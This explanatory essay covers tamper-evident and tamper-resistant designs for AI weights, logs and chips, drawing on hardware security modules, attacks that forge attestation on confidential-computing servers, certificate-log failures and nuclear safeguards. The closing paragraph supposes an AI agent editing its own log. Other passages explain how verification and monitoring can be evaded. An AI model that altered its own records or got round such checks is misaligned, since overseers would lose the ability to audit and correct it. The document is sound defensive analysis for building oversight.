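A recordable disc is the simplest kind of **write-once storage**, also called WORM ("write once, read many"). The drive's laser makes permanent marks in the disc, which a drive can read many times. Companies can get a similar effect from ordinary disks with software that blocks attempts to change or delete a file before a set date. This is weaker because it depends on who controls the software and the disks.

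With write-once storage, the employee in the earlier example couldn't have changed entry 2 of the medical assistant's log from "Engineer turns off the dose check" to "Engineer reviews the dose check". But the employee could have altered a copy, burned it onto a new write-once disc and destroyed the old one. The hospital would still have needed an anchor to notice the swap.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require write-once storage for the electronic records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. In October 2022 it voted to let firms choose between write-once storage and a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The SEC (2022) said the audit-trail option would fit how firms actually keep records while still protecting the originals.

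The conditions are in the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide for small firms. For as long as the firm has to keep a record, the trail must include:

- every change to the record and every deletion, even of a part
- the date and time of each action
- the person who did it, if there was one
- anything else that it takes to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

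A hash chain alone can't re-create the original entry. If somebody edits entry 2, investigators can tell from the old hash, 7c1e, that the entry has changed, but they can't work out the old text from the hash. They can only test guesses. If a colleague remembers the exact wording, they can hash it together with the previous entry's hash and see whether they get 7c1e. This might work for a one-line entry in a standard format, but it's hopeless for a 600-word answer from a language model.

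A log has to be recoverable as well as tamper-evident, because evidence of a deletion doesn't bring the record back. The logging system can save each new version beside the old one and send a copy to somebody the employee can't reach. Logs take up little storage. At 512 bytes per entry, the size in the Agent Flight Recorder, 100,000 entries a day come to about 19 GB a year. Entries that contain whole conversations would take up more.

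The SEC's rule is an incomplete model for AI logs because the firm keeps its own audit trail. Before the rule changed, a firm also had to engage an outside party who had access to the records and promised to give regulators what they needed to download them. Now one of the firm's own executives can make that promise instead. This may be reasonable for brokers, who are examined regularly, but a hospital that suspects an AI developer of editing the log would want either an outside party with access to the records or an anchor.

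Recoverability also conflicts with a patient's right to have data erased. The company can still encrypt each patient's details with a separate key and delete the key to make them unreadable, but only if it keeps the keys somewhere it can erase them, not on the same permanent disc as the log.

### Boxes that erase their keys

Members of the Walker family sold US Navy keys to the Russians for more than 20 years. Afterwards, engineers aimed "to reduce the street value of key material to zero", according to *Tamper Resistance*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook. They could put a key in a device that made extraction difficult or in one that made it obvious. The second option works because a navy that knows a key was stolen can replace it.

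Banks protect their most important keys in **hardware security modules**, which are small computers in strong metal cases. A module uses the key on request but isn't supposed to let it out. In early models, the power supply of the key memory ran through switches in the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys, even when a maintenance crew was only changing the batteries. The bank's staff then had to load the keys again. Later designs set the electronics in a solid block of epoxy, and the best ones also surrounded the electronics with a membrane full of fine conducting lines, so that cutting a line erased the keys.

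The best-studied module is the IBM 4758, from around 2000. Anderson and his students spent about five years trying to break it and never found a way through the hardware, but they found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. These flaws let a programmer who could send commands to the module extract PINs or keys through its normal connection.

An AI developer could keep its signing key in such a module, which would protect the key from hackers and most employees. The module would give less protection to a hospital that distrusts the developer, because it signs whatever its owner submits, including a doctored log.

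Modules that react to tampering can also react to harmless events, such as getting cold during shipping. Many contain temperature alarms because extreme cold can help an attacker. But an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson's team has bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival.

The US government's standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. In outline, their physical requirements are:

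| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys when somebody opens a cover, and seals with unique identities |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that erase the keys wherever somebody breaks in, and protection against extreme temperatures, abnormal voltages and deliberately caused faults |

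The unique identities are new in this version, as atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) explains.

Under earlier versions of the standard, the security gap between level 3 and level 4 was much larger than the numbering suggests. According to *Tamper Resistance*, somebody with a Swiss army knife could sometimes defeat a level 3 module, and a banker choosing between modules probably wouldn't know this. Buyers often care more about certification than security, so manufacturers spend what it takes to get the certificate.

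### Enclosures that generate the key

A module that erases its keys needs a battery, because the sensors have to work while the power is off. It would be simpler if the key disappeared on its own when somebody broke the case. In 2000 Oliver and Fritz Kömmerling proposed a way to do this, by mixing metal fibers into a chip's packaging. The general method is:

1. The manufacturer makes an enclosure with random physical details that nobody can copy, such as the position of the fibers or the exact electrical properties of a mesh in the wall.
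2. Each time the device starts, it measures these details and computes a key from them, correcting for small measurement errors.
3. The device uses the key to decrypt its data or sign its reports.
4. If somebody drills through the wall, the measurements change. The device computes the wrong key and can't decrypt anything.

Engineers call this a **physically unclonable function**, or PUF. The device doesn't store the key anywhere while the power is off. Damage to this enclosure destroys the secret directly, whereas Johnston's Time Trap has to detect an intruder in time to erase its secret.

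However, the device has to compute the key to use it, and a sophisticated attacker may be able to read it from the running circuits. Computing the key can also take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks. In his chapter, Anderson is skeptical of the stronger marketing claims for PUFs, partly because some program on the chip must always be able to read the result.

### Enclosures for AI chips

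These ideas could also protect the chips that run AI models. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study, describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor an AI chip and sign statements about its work, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size. An enclosure would stop the chip's owner from tampering with the chip or the processor.

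They compare tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures:

| | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes | Seals, cameras and regular inspections | Sensors, usually a battery, and a way to erase keys or disable the chip |
| After tampering | An inspector finds out later | The enclosure reacts at once |
| What it can support | Claims about how the owner has used the chip | Promises about how the owner will use it, as well |
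| Likely cost of a false alarm | An investigation | A dead chip |

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would be simpler and perhaps quicker to build. Inspectors of nuclear material already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centers have the cameras. But the enclosure is useful only if inspectors can get to the chips, and only "where misuse does not need to be prevented immediately". It deters a covert adversary, who cheats only if nobody will find out. A government that had decided to leave a treaty could break the seals and keep using the chips.

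To prevent that, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the intruder could disable the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to do this, including a voltage surge from charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing designs. Building thousands of one-way switches into the chip would be more effective but would require a new chip. Erasing keys is less destructive, but the chip must then be unable to work without them. If the key only unlocks the chip's basic software, for example, one leaked copy of that software could make every disabled chip usable again.

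A false alarm is also much more serious when the enclosure destroys the chip. If a data center has 100,000 chips and the sensors misfire on one in 1,000 each year, it loses 100 chips a year. With tamper-evident enclosures, it would have to investigate 100 false alarms instead.

Old-fashioned seals might be good enough for chips, even though experts can defeat them, because a cheat would have to defeat so many. Suppose each defeat has a 5% chance of leaving a mark that inspectors find. A cheat who opens one enclosure has a 95% chance of going undetected, but that falls to about 0.6% for 100 enclosures if inspectors check all of them and the chance of detection is independent for each. If the cheat has a method that leaves no detectable trace, all 100 will pass. Some of Johnston and Garcia's defeats left no such trace, as far as they knew.

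Cooling makes any enclosure harder to build. A current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall without giving an intruder a way in. Maintenance is also a problem because it would be safest never to open an enclosure after sealing it. If each chip has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34% chance of needing at least one repair, and one with 72 chips has a 98% chance. A large enclosure would therefore need spare chips inside, but it would be easier to design because its designers could ignore the details of each chip.

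Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centers that companies were planning. They estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, which is one reason to prefer a system that engineers can retrofit. They also doubted that any enclosure would keep out a determined state. Only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the highest FIPS rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne thought that state attackers probably could, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

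In November 2026 AMD announced a commercial product that is a partial step in this direction, a line of chips with a second, sensor-filled chip bonded to the back. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the press release, the main chip won't start if somebody has damaged or removed the protective one. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027. The chips are for equipment such as defense systems and network hardware. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion simple operations per second, less than a fifth of the figure Petrie and Aarne give for NVIDIA's H100, an older data-center chip.

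### Attacks on protected machines

The servers that now run AI models have no such enclosure and rely instead on the encrypted memory of trusted execution environments. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that get around the encryption with a small circuit board installed inside the server.

A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the device for Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes some of the Battering RAM team, presents the most recent attack. The other two costs in the table come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) for WireTap and SecurityWeek for TEE.fail.

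| Attack | Published | Cost of the device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory |
| WireTap | By October 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Compromised Intel servers with the older memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD servers, and broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs |
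| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Interfered with protected machines on current Intel and AMD servers, and forged attestation reports on Intel's |

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as the device, and DDRop requires similar control. This rules out a burglar with a few minutes in the server room and no other access, but not a developer that owns the servers.

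DDRop is the most worrying of the four for the hospital. De Meulemeester and colleagues ran their own program on an Intel server and obtained a valid report that identified it as an approved one. That report would pass the hospital software's checks of the signature, the measurement and the random number. They also read a victim's memory and then put everything back, so that the victim "showed no sign of tampering" (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). An optional, stronger setting on Intel's chips would have prevented this second attack but not the forged report.

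The manufacturers say they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and adds that AMD doesn't plan a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from KU Leuven and other universities. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different flaw that AMD patched as an extra precaution, even though exploiting it also requires physical access.

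That flaw was in software that AMD could update. Manufacturers also used software to fix BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The newer attacks exploit how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require a hardware change. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this class of attack. To cover the much larger memory of a cloud server, chip designers left out the guarantee that the processor always reads the latest data.

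All this changes what attestation is worth, depending on who houses the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design trusts whoever physically hosts the server not to attack the hardware, while distrusting whoever runs the server's control software. In most clouds, that is the same company. The hospital's position would be:

- **The developer rents servers from a cloud company.** The developer controls the software but can't get at the hardware. Attestation is still good evidence, if the hospital trusts the cloud company to keep the developer and dishonest technicians away from the machines.
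- **The developer runs its own data center.** The party that the hospital is checking has everything these attacks require. A valid report is then much weaker evidence unless somebody else controls access to the servers.

Schemes that build on attestation have the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of large generative models, explicitly excludes physical attacks, including GPU swaps. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organization's endorsement to the hardware's report, so that the hospital would learn who vouches for the machine as well as what the chip reports it is running. Guarding the building doesn't fully solve the problem either. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a technician could install the device, somebody could plant it before delivery, or a government could demand access.

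Because the recent attacks require someone to open the server, sealing the case might help. An inspector could use numbered seals and watch them with cameras. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining trusted execution environments with tamper evidence in this way. The inspector would have to examine the inside of each server before sealing it, since a seal would also protect an attack device already inside.

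### How small the protected part can be

Tamper-evident designs always seem to depend on something that resists tampering, because the evidence has to be harder to alter than the thing it is about. A hash check needs a root that the developer can't replace and a computer that hasn't been compromised to make the comparison. A signature needs a private key that only the signer has. An audit log needs an anchor and a recorder that accurately records what happened. Even the safety button on a jar works only because most people can't restore the vacuum.

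A hash printed in a newspaper resists tampering without special hardware, because anyone can alter their own copy but nobody can change them all. Anderson's chapter makes a similar point about computers, noting that if only integrity and availability matter, several servers can do the same work and vote on the result, and none of them has to be tamper-resistant. Keeping multiple copies does not protect a secret, however.

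Tamper resistance also depends on tamper evidence, because a resistant design without evidence can fail while everyone still relies on it. KU Leuven warns that someone with access to the server could carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace", and a forged DDRop report looks like any other. Tamper-responsive modules are a partial exception, but only for attacks that trigger their sensors. The module then erases its keys and stops working, which its owner notices. If a signing key is stolen, a public log of signatures like Sigstore's provides some of the missing evidence.

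It would be too quick to conclude that the choice between the two kinds of design disappears. Somebody still has to decide what to put behind the lock, and the smallest possible protected part varies enormously:

| Aim | What has to resist tampering | Does it have to stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that weights or records are unchanged | A 32-byte root | No |
| Show who vouched for a file | A private key, often 32 bytes | Yes |
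| Show that a log is complete | A recorder at every point where events occur | No, but nobody must be able to bypass it |
| Show which model is answering | The processor and memory that run the model | The signing keys must |
| Keep the weights from being copied | Every machine that holds them unencrypted | Yes |

Hashing reduces the amount of data that must be protected to check integrity. The root hash of a 140 GB model is more than four billion times smaller than the model, and the developer can give it to everybody. A tamper-evident design with a very small tamper-resistant core is therefore the obvious choice for weights and records that do not change.

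A hash can't show that a log is complete, because it can't cover an event that nobody recorded. But the recorder can be much simpler than the machine it monitors. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip could recheck the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units. The processor could also be open to inspection, since its design wouldn't reveal the chipmaker's secrets. Cankaya's design for rival countries that don't trust each other's chips uses an even smaller recorder, a tap that only copies and hashes the traffic.

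Encryption makes weights easier to keep secret while they are in storage, because the developer can encrypt all 140 GB and then only has to protect a 32-byte key, which can be kept in a module like the IBM 4758. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to answer a question, and the developer then has to protect whole racks of hot, expensive machines that need regular repairs.

This probably explains much of the difference between the bank module that withstood five years of attacks and the cloud servers that researchers compromised with $159 of parts. IBM could wrap its small computer in a sensing membrane, but cloud companies have far more memory to protect, in modules outside the processor that a technician can unplug. Until chipmakers find a way to enclose all that memory, the data center itself may be the smallest practical enclosure for a large model in use.

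## When finding out afterwards is enough

Enclosing a whole data center is expensive, while a hash or an anchored log costs very little. The case for relying on the cheaper protection rests on five premises:

1. Somebody examines the evidence.
2. They examine it while they can still do something useful.
3. They can tell whether a fault or a person caused the mismatch, and which person.
4. A cheat expects to lose more by getting caught than to gain by cheating.
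5. If somebody cheats anyway, the victims can bear the harm or undo it.

If all these conditions hold, cheating doesn't have to be impossible. Strength in some can make up for weakness in others, because detection can either deter people from cheating or catch them soon enough to repair the damage. Both require someone to check for tampering. For example, a company that can restore its log from a clean copy doesn't need deterrence, while a treaty doesn't need a means of repair if all its members are deterred from cheating.

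### Certificates that stood in public for months

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, relies on somebody noticing a false certificate and objecting. In one recent case, this took a year and a half.

The network company Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. A criminal who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could also intercept the traffic might pose as the service and send people to the wrong sites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes, but the others remained valid for between nine days and more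 than three months.

The certificates were in public logs, but the first public comment that Cloudflare lists is a Hacker News post on September 1, 2025. Two days later, Zhang (2025) reported in *Incident Report*, on a public mailing list, that three were still valid. Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before its team noticed one on a mailing list. It then replied within 34 minutes, and Fina revoked the remaining certificates by the next morning.

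Cloudflare operates certificate logs and runs a service that warns customers about false certificates, but it says that it failed in three ways. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It hadn't filtered its alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them. And because there were so many alerts, it hadn't turned them on for all of its own domains.

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had entered the addresses incorrectly. Cloudflare found no sign that anybody had misused them. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's and Android's software didn't. Fina also said that the private keys had never left its control, but Cloudflare can't verify this, and it probably couldn't have seen somebody intercepting traffic on its way to the service. Late detection ended the risk, but it didn't establish whether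 anybody had misused the certificates before then.

Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate is in a log, but most of the programs that look up addresses don't. A malicious authority could have kept the certificates out of the logs, and those programs would still have accepted them.

A hospital that relies on a tamper-evident log should therefore decide who checks it, how often, and who takes over when that person is away. It could also test the process by inserting a deliberate error in a log and seeing whether anyone objects. Catching an edit requires every step of the process to work, so the chances of success at each step multiply. If the software flags 95% of edits, staff open half of the alerts, and they pursue 40% of the alerts they open, the hospital catches only 19% of edits.

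Some checks aren't possible yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't currently verify an agreement to regulate computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort.

### How nuclear inspectors define "in time"

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The agency has had to put numbers on how soon it must detect a diversion. Its official objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

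"Timely" depends on the conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives these estimates:

| Material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Unused compounds and mixtures containing them | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
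| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary factories and tested the rest of the bomb. Inspectors should find a diversion in about the time the conversion would take. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that slower detection may be acceptable in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

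Even these deadlines are hard to meet. A complete inventory of a plant that processes plutonium requires stopping production and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes more than ten days. In a 1983 booklet, the IAEA therefore set itself a goal of two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It used partial inventories to check material moving through a plant, and seals and cameras to watch stationary material. When inspectors checked a random sample of items, they aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

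None of this physically stops a government from taking the plutonium. The booklet distinguishes safeguards from "physical protection", the national systems that guard nuclear material against thieves and terrorists. Physical protection must cover much smaller amounts, because even a little plutonium is dangerous if such people get it. Safeguards are aimed at the government itself, which could order its guards to open the door. The IAEA thought that inspections strict enough to counter every far-fetched scheme would resemble physical protection, and that states wouldn't accept them.

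An AI developer is in a similar position to that government, because its own locks can't reassure a hospital that doubts the developer itself.

### An edited log, a swapped model and a stolen model

The nuclear rule suggests a similar test for AI systems, comparing the time until someone checks for tampering with the time until the harm becomes permanent.

An edited log does most of its harm when somebody relies on it. Suppose a hospital employee changes an entry in March and investigators read the log in June. If the hospital compares the log with an anchor every night and keeps a copy of the entries, it can restore the original entry months before anyone needs it, so detection is enough. Detection has to be much faster if a monitoring program reads the log to stop an agent that is about to do damage.

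The harm from a swapped model accumulates until somebody discovers the swap. Suppose a cheaper substitute gives one extra dangerous dose per 10,000 answers and the hospital asks 1,000 questions a day, which means one extra dangerous dose every ten days on average. If the hospital checks the model weekly and the check always works, a swap causes at most 0.7 extra dangerous doses on average before it is discovered. With a yearly check, that limit rises to about 36. If a pharmacist reviews every dose and catches 95% of the dangerous ones, fewer than two of those 36 reach a patient. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a dangerous dose does. Where one mistake could kill and nobody reviews the answers, the hospital should insist on attestation before it accepts any answers.

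**A stolen model** can't be taken back, so the alarm has to come before the thief has a complete copy. If copying the 140 GB model takes three hours, a nightly check would probably come too late, although the developer could still change its keys, warn other companies and help the police. If a limit on outgoing data makes the theft take 13 days, a daily check that detected the theft would leave the thief with less than a tenth of the file. Resistance and detection work together here, as in Weingart's vault.

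### A certificate log spoiled by one bit

Someone who checks in time still has to work out what the evidence means. On June 30, 2021, a monitoring program computed the root of a certificate log called Yeti 2022 from its first 65,569,149 entries, and the result didn't match the root the log's operator had signed. The same mismatch would have appeared if the operator had secretly altered a certificate.

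In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021), who runs the monitoring program, describes tracing the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash wasn't in the tree. The operator reported that a single bit had changed before the root was signed. Ayer checked this by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and found that one of the resulting hashes was in the tree.

Andrew Ayer posted the hashes in text form to an industry mailing list. The correct hash begins with "ty69" and the damaged one with "ti69". Ayer thought the most likely cause was a hardware error from "a cosmic ray or the like".

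The explanation is convincing because the damaged hash differs from the original in only one of its 256 bits. If the operator had substituted a false certificate, about half the bits would have changed. Nobody could feasibly have found a false certificate that matched the damaged hash. A saboteur could still have flipped the bit to ruin the log, but the evidence rules out the fraud that the log exists to expose.

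The operator couldn't repair the log. Changing the entry to fit the damaged hash would have required reversing the hash function. Signing a corrected root would have created two signed roots for the same log size, as would happen if a dishonest operator kept two versions of the log. So the log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

Such failures aren't rare. Ayer counts seven earlier logs that had failed. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) announced the retirement of more Yeti logs after database failures that the operator couldn't repair. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the retirement of another after unrecoverable errors.

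According to Ayer, neither Yeti 2022 nor the seven earlier failures affected people browsing the web. Chrome and Apple required each certificate to have promises from at least two logs, and up to five for longer-lasting certificates, so losing one log didn't make a certificate unusable. Browsers could also retire the log without first deciding whether anybody was to blame, which made it easier to be fair to the operator. Similarly, if a hospital and an auditor each keep a copy of the medical assistant's log, a fault in one copy needn't become a dispute.

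### Ten false alarms a day

Even a very low error rate can produce enough false alarms to be a nuisance. Cankaya expects a system for verifying AI agreements to screen millions of computing jobs daily, even if it samples only a small share of them. If it makes a million checks a day and one honest job in 100,000 fails by accident, staff will get ten false alarms a day. If there is also a real breach every hundred days, they will get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and an inspector who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9% of the time.

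Repeating the failed checks helps a lot. Suppose that only one accidental mismatch in 100 recurs on a second computer, while a real breach always does:

| Alarms in 100 days | False | Real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| After a second check | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| After a third check, on another type of computer | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |

The third row assumes that the next check again removes 99% of the false alarms. That is plausible for false alarms caused by cosmic rays, but not for those caused by a software bug, which would produce the same mismatch every time if all the computers ran the same program. Running different programs written by different teams would help.

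Nuclear inspectors have long experience of false alarms. The IAEA's booklet describes many anomalies every year, usually caused by printing errors, misinterpretation, measurement errors or broken instruments. The agency said at the time that it had resolved every one. It also said that its 5% limit on false alarms was used only to choose sample sizes. The real rate of false accusations was far lower, because inspectors looked for innocent explanations before drawing a conclusion.

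The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* is much more critical. It describes discrepancies at plants handling plutonium in Japan and Europe that remained unresolved "for years or even decades" because the IAEA was reluctant to treat them as violations. Leaving an investigation open without a deadline can end up protecting a cheater.

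### From a mismatch to a finding

Cankaya leaves the details of an investigation for the prover and verifier to negotiate, but wants them to test the system first to learn which innocent faults are typical. The hospital and the developer could write steps like these into their contract:

1. Within an hour, the verifier repeats the comparison on a different computer.
2. Within a day, both sides look for known faults, such as a flipped bit or a program that saved an entry's fields in a different order. A fault counts as an explanation only if it reproduces the exact mismatch.
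3. Within three days, they compare every independent copy of the log and find the first entry that differs.
4. Within a week, the developer gives the underlying data to an examiner whom both sides accepted when they signed the contract.
5. If that doesn't settle the matter, the examiner inspects the computers and interviews the staff.
6. After 30 days, the examiner reports a fault, a deliberate breach, or a failure to explain the mismatch. The contract specifies what happens in each case.

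The deadlines are only examples, but the third possible finding is essential. Without it, a developer could escape by destroying the evidence that would show intent. Similarly, in nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's director general must report when the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* contrasts this formulation with clear violations, such as a detected diversion or a refusal to allow inspections. The agency's objective also includes the phrase "for purposes unknown," which, according to another IAEA document, means that inspectors "[do] not have to attempt to determine" what became of the diverted material.

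A rule that punishes unexplained losses will sometimes punish an honest developer for bad luck, so the penalty should probably be smaller than for proven fraud. A dishonest developer will then try to make fraud look like bad luck, but the pattern of losses can reveal this. If faults destroy one entry in 100,000 at random, the chance that they destroy the particular entry investigators need after an accident is only one in 100,000, so a developer who loses that entry should face close questioning.

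The verifier may also have to convince somebody else, such as a court. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) discusses cryptographic methods that let an honest party catch a cheat but not prove the cheating to outsiders. It credits Asharov and Orlandi with a 2012 improvement that gives the honest party a proof any third party can check. Digital signatures already provide such proof for logs, since a developer's signatures on two conflicting roots are themselves the evidence. But the signatures alone don't show whether the developer did it deliberately, so the investigation is still necessary.

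Statistical evidence is weaker in a single case. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) gives the example of a party who should send a random bit but always sends 1. Nobody can prove cheating from one message, because an honest party sends 1 half the time. Similarly, one odd answer from the medical assistant doesn't prove that the developer swapped the model, although hundreds might.

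### Making cheating unprofitable

Cryptographers used to design mostly for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that protected against malicious parties were usually too slow to be practical. Aumann and Lindell proposed a third kind, the **covert adversary**, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They argue that this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats, who can't risk the embarrassment.

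Their definition gives each protocol a **deterrence factor**, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The requirement scales with p because a party that behaves honestly 99% of the time can't be caught more than 1% of the time. The honest parties must also never accuse someone who hasn't cheated, which is harder to guarantee on real hardware than in a mathematical model because cosmic rays can cause errors that look like cheating.

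One of their protocols shows why settling for less than certainty saves so much work. Two parties want to compute something from their private data, and one of them prepares an encrypted version of the calculation. To discourage that party from preparing a false one, the protocol asks for ℓ versions. The other party picks all but one at random, opens them for inspection, and uses the last. If one version in ten is false, it escapes inspection only one time in ten. The protocol also splits each bit of input into m random pieces to block a different trick. Altogether,

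ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ)

When ℓ and m are both 3, ε is 1/2. Raising both to 10 increases ε to about 9/10. Another protocol, which protected against malicious parties, needed a security setting of at least 680, although its designers hoped to reduce it to 160.

How high the chance of detection must be depends on what is at stake. Cankaya summarizes the condition for deterrence like this:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

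Suppose the developer would gain $10 million by serving a cheaper model and would lose $50 million if the hospital found out. The chance of detection has to be above 20% to deter the developer. The hospital in the earlier example ignored half of its alerts and caught 19% of edits, which is just below that threshold.

If the penalty is only 5, no detection rate is high enough to deter a developer, because even one that is certain to be caught comes out 5 ahead.

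This assumes that the cheat keeps the gain. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition requires that a party who is caught learns nothing from cheating, and they observe that there is less deterrence against robbing a bank if the robber may keep the money. If the developer has to hand back the 10 as well as pay the penalty, the condition becomes

chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty)

With a penalty of 50, the threshold falls from 20% to about 17%. With a penalty of 5, deterrence becomes possible, but only if the chance of detection is above 67%. A contract that lets the hospital reclaim its fees may therefore be a stronger deterrent than a modest fine. This remedy isn't available against someone who has stolen weights, because nobody can be sure of taking back every copy.

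### What a 1% sample catches

Checking everything is often too expensive, so a verifier may check only a random sample. If each record has a 1% chance of being checked, and a check always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one of k false records is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

| False records | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 23 | 21% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the sample deters someone who needs to falsify 23 records or more. Someone who needs to falsify only 22 has a 19.8% chance of being caught and would still expect to profit. To deter someone who needs to falsify only one record, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain.

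Sampling therefore works best when cheating has to be done on a large scale. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, make a related point about agreements on AI development, where a cheat would have to compromise many chips. They accept that some people would probably get hold of small amounts of unmonitored computing power, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. Cankaya similarly aims to make cheating either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

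The hospital should check every record that could be decisive on its own, such as an entry about the dose check, and randomly sample the routine ones. There are probably few enough decisive records that checking them all would take little work.

The formula also assumes that a cheater doesn't know in advance whether an attack will be detected. Cankaya points out that an attacker can build a replica of the verification system and practice in secret. If one attack in ten works and the attacker tries only that one on the real system, the 90% detection rate from the tests doesn't apply. Several different layers of detection make this harder, because the attacker has to get past all of them every time. Aarne and Petrie also propose having national intelligence agencies look for violations, and an attacker can't practice against an informant inside its own organization.

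### Cheats who accept getting caught

Deterrence fails if the cheat doesn't mind being caught. According to the IAEA's booklet, detection may not be a meaningful risk to a state that expects no effective sanctions, and states are very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would impose. The booklet describes the collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 as not very effective.

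A state that has been cheating in secret can also withdraw openly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. No member had done so when the booklet appeared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The inspectors had given other governments years of warning, but that didn't prevent the test. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if a government decided that a few months' advantage was worth more than its reputation.

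Companies can reach similar conclusions. A developer that is about to run out of money can lose only what it has left, however large the fine. If it owns 5 and could gain 10, a penalty of 50 deters it no more than a penalty of 5. The people who make the decision may also not be the ones who bear the penalty. A manager who needs good results this quarter may have left the company by the time an audit finds the altered record.

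It is even less clear what would deter an AI agent from editing its own log. Its developer can switch it off or retrain it, but that prospect is a deterrent only if it changes how the agent behaves. The agent may also have finished its task by then. It seems safer to keep the log where agents can't alter it than to rely on the threat of an investigation.

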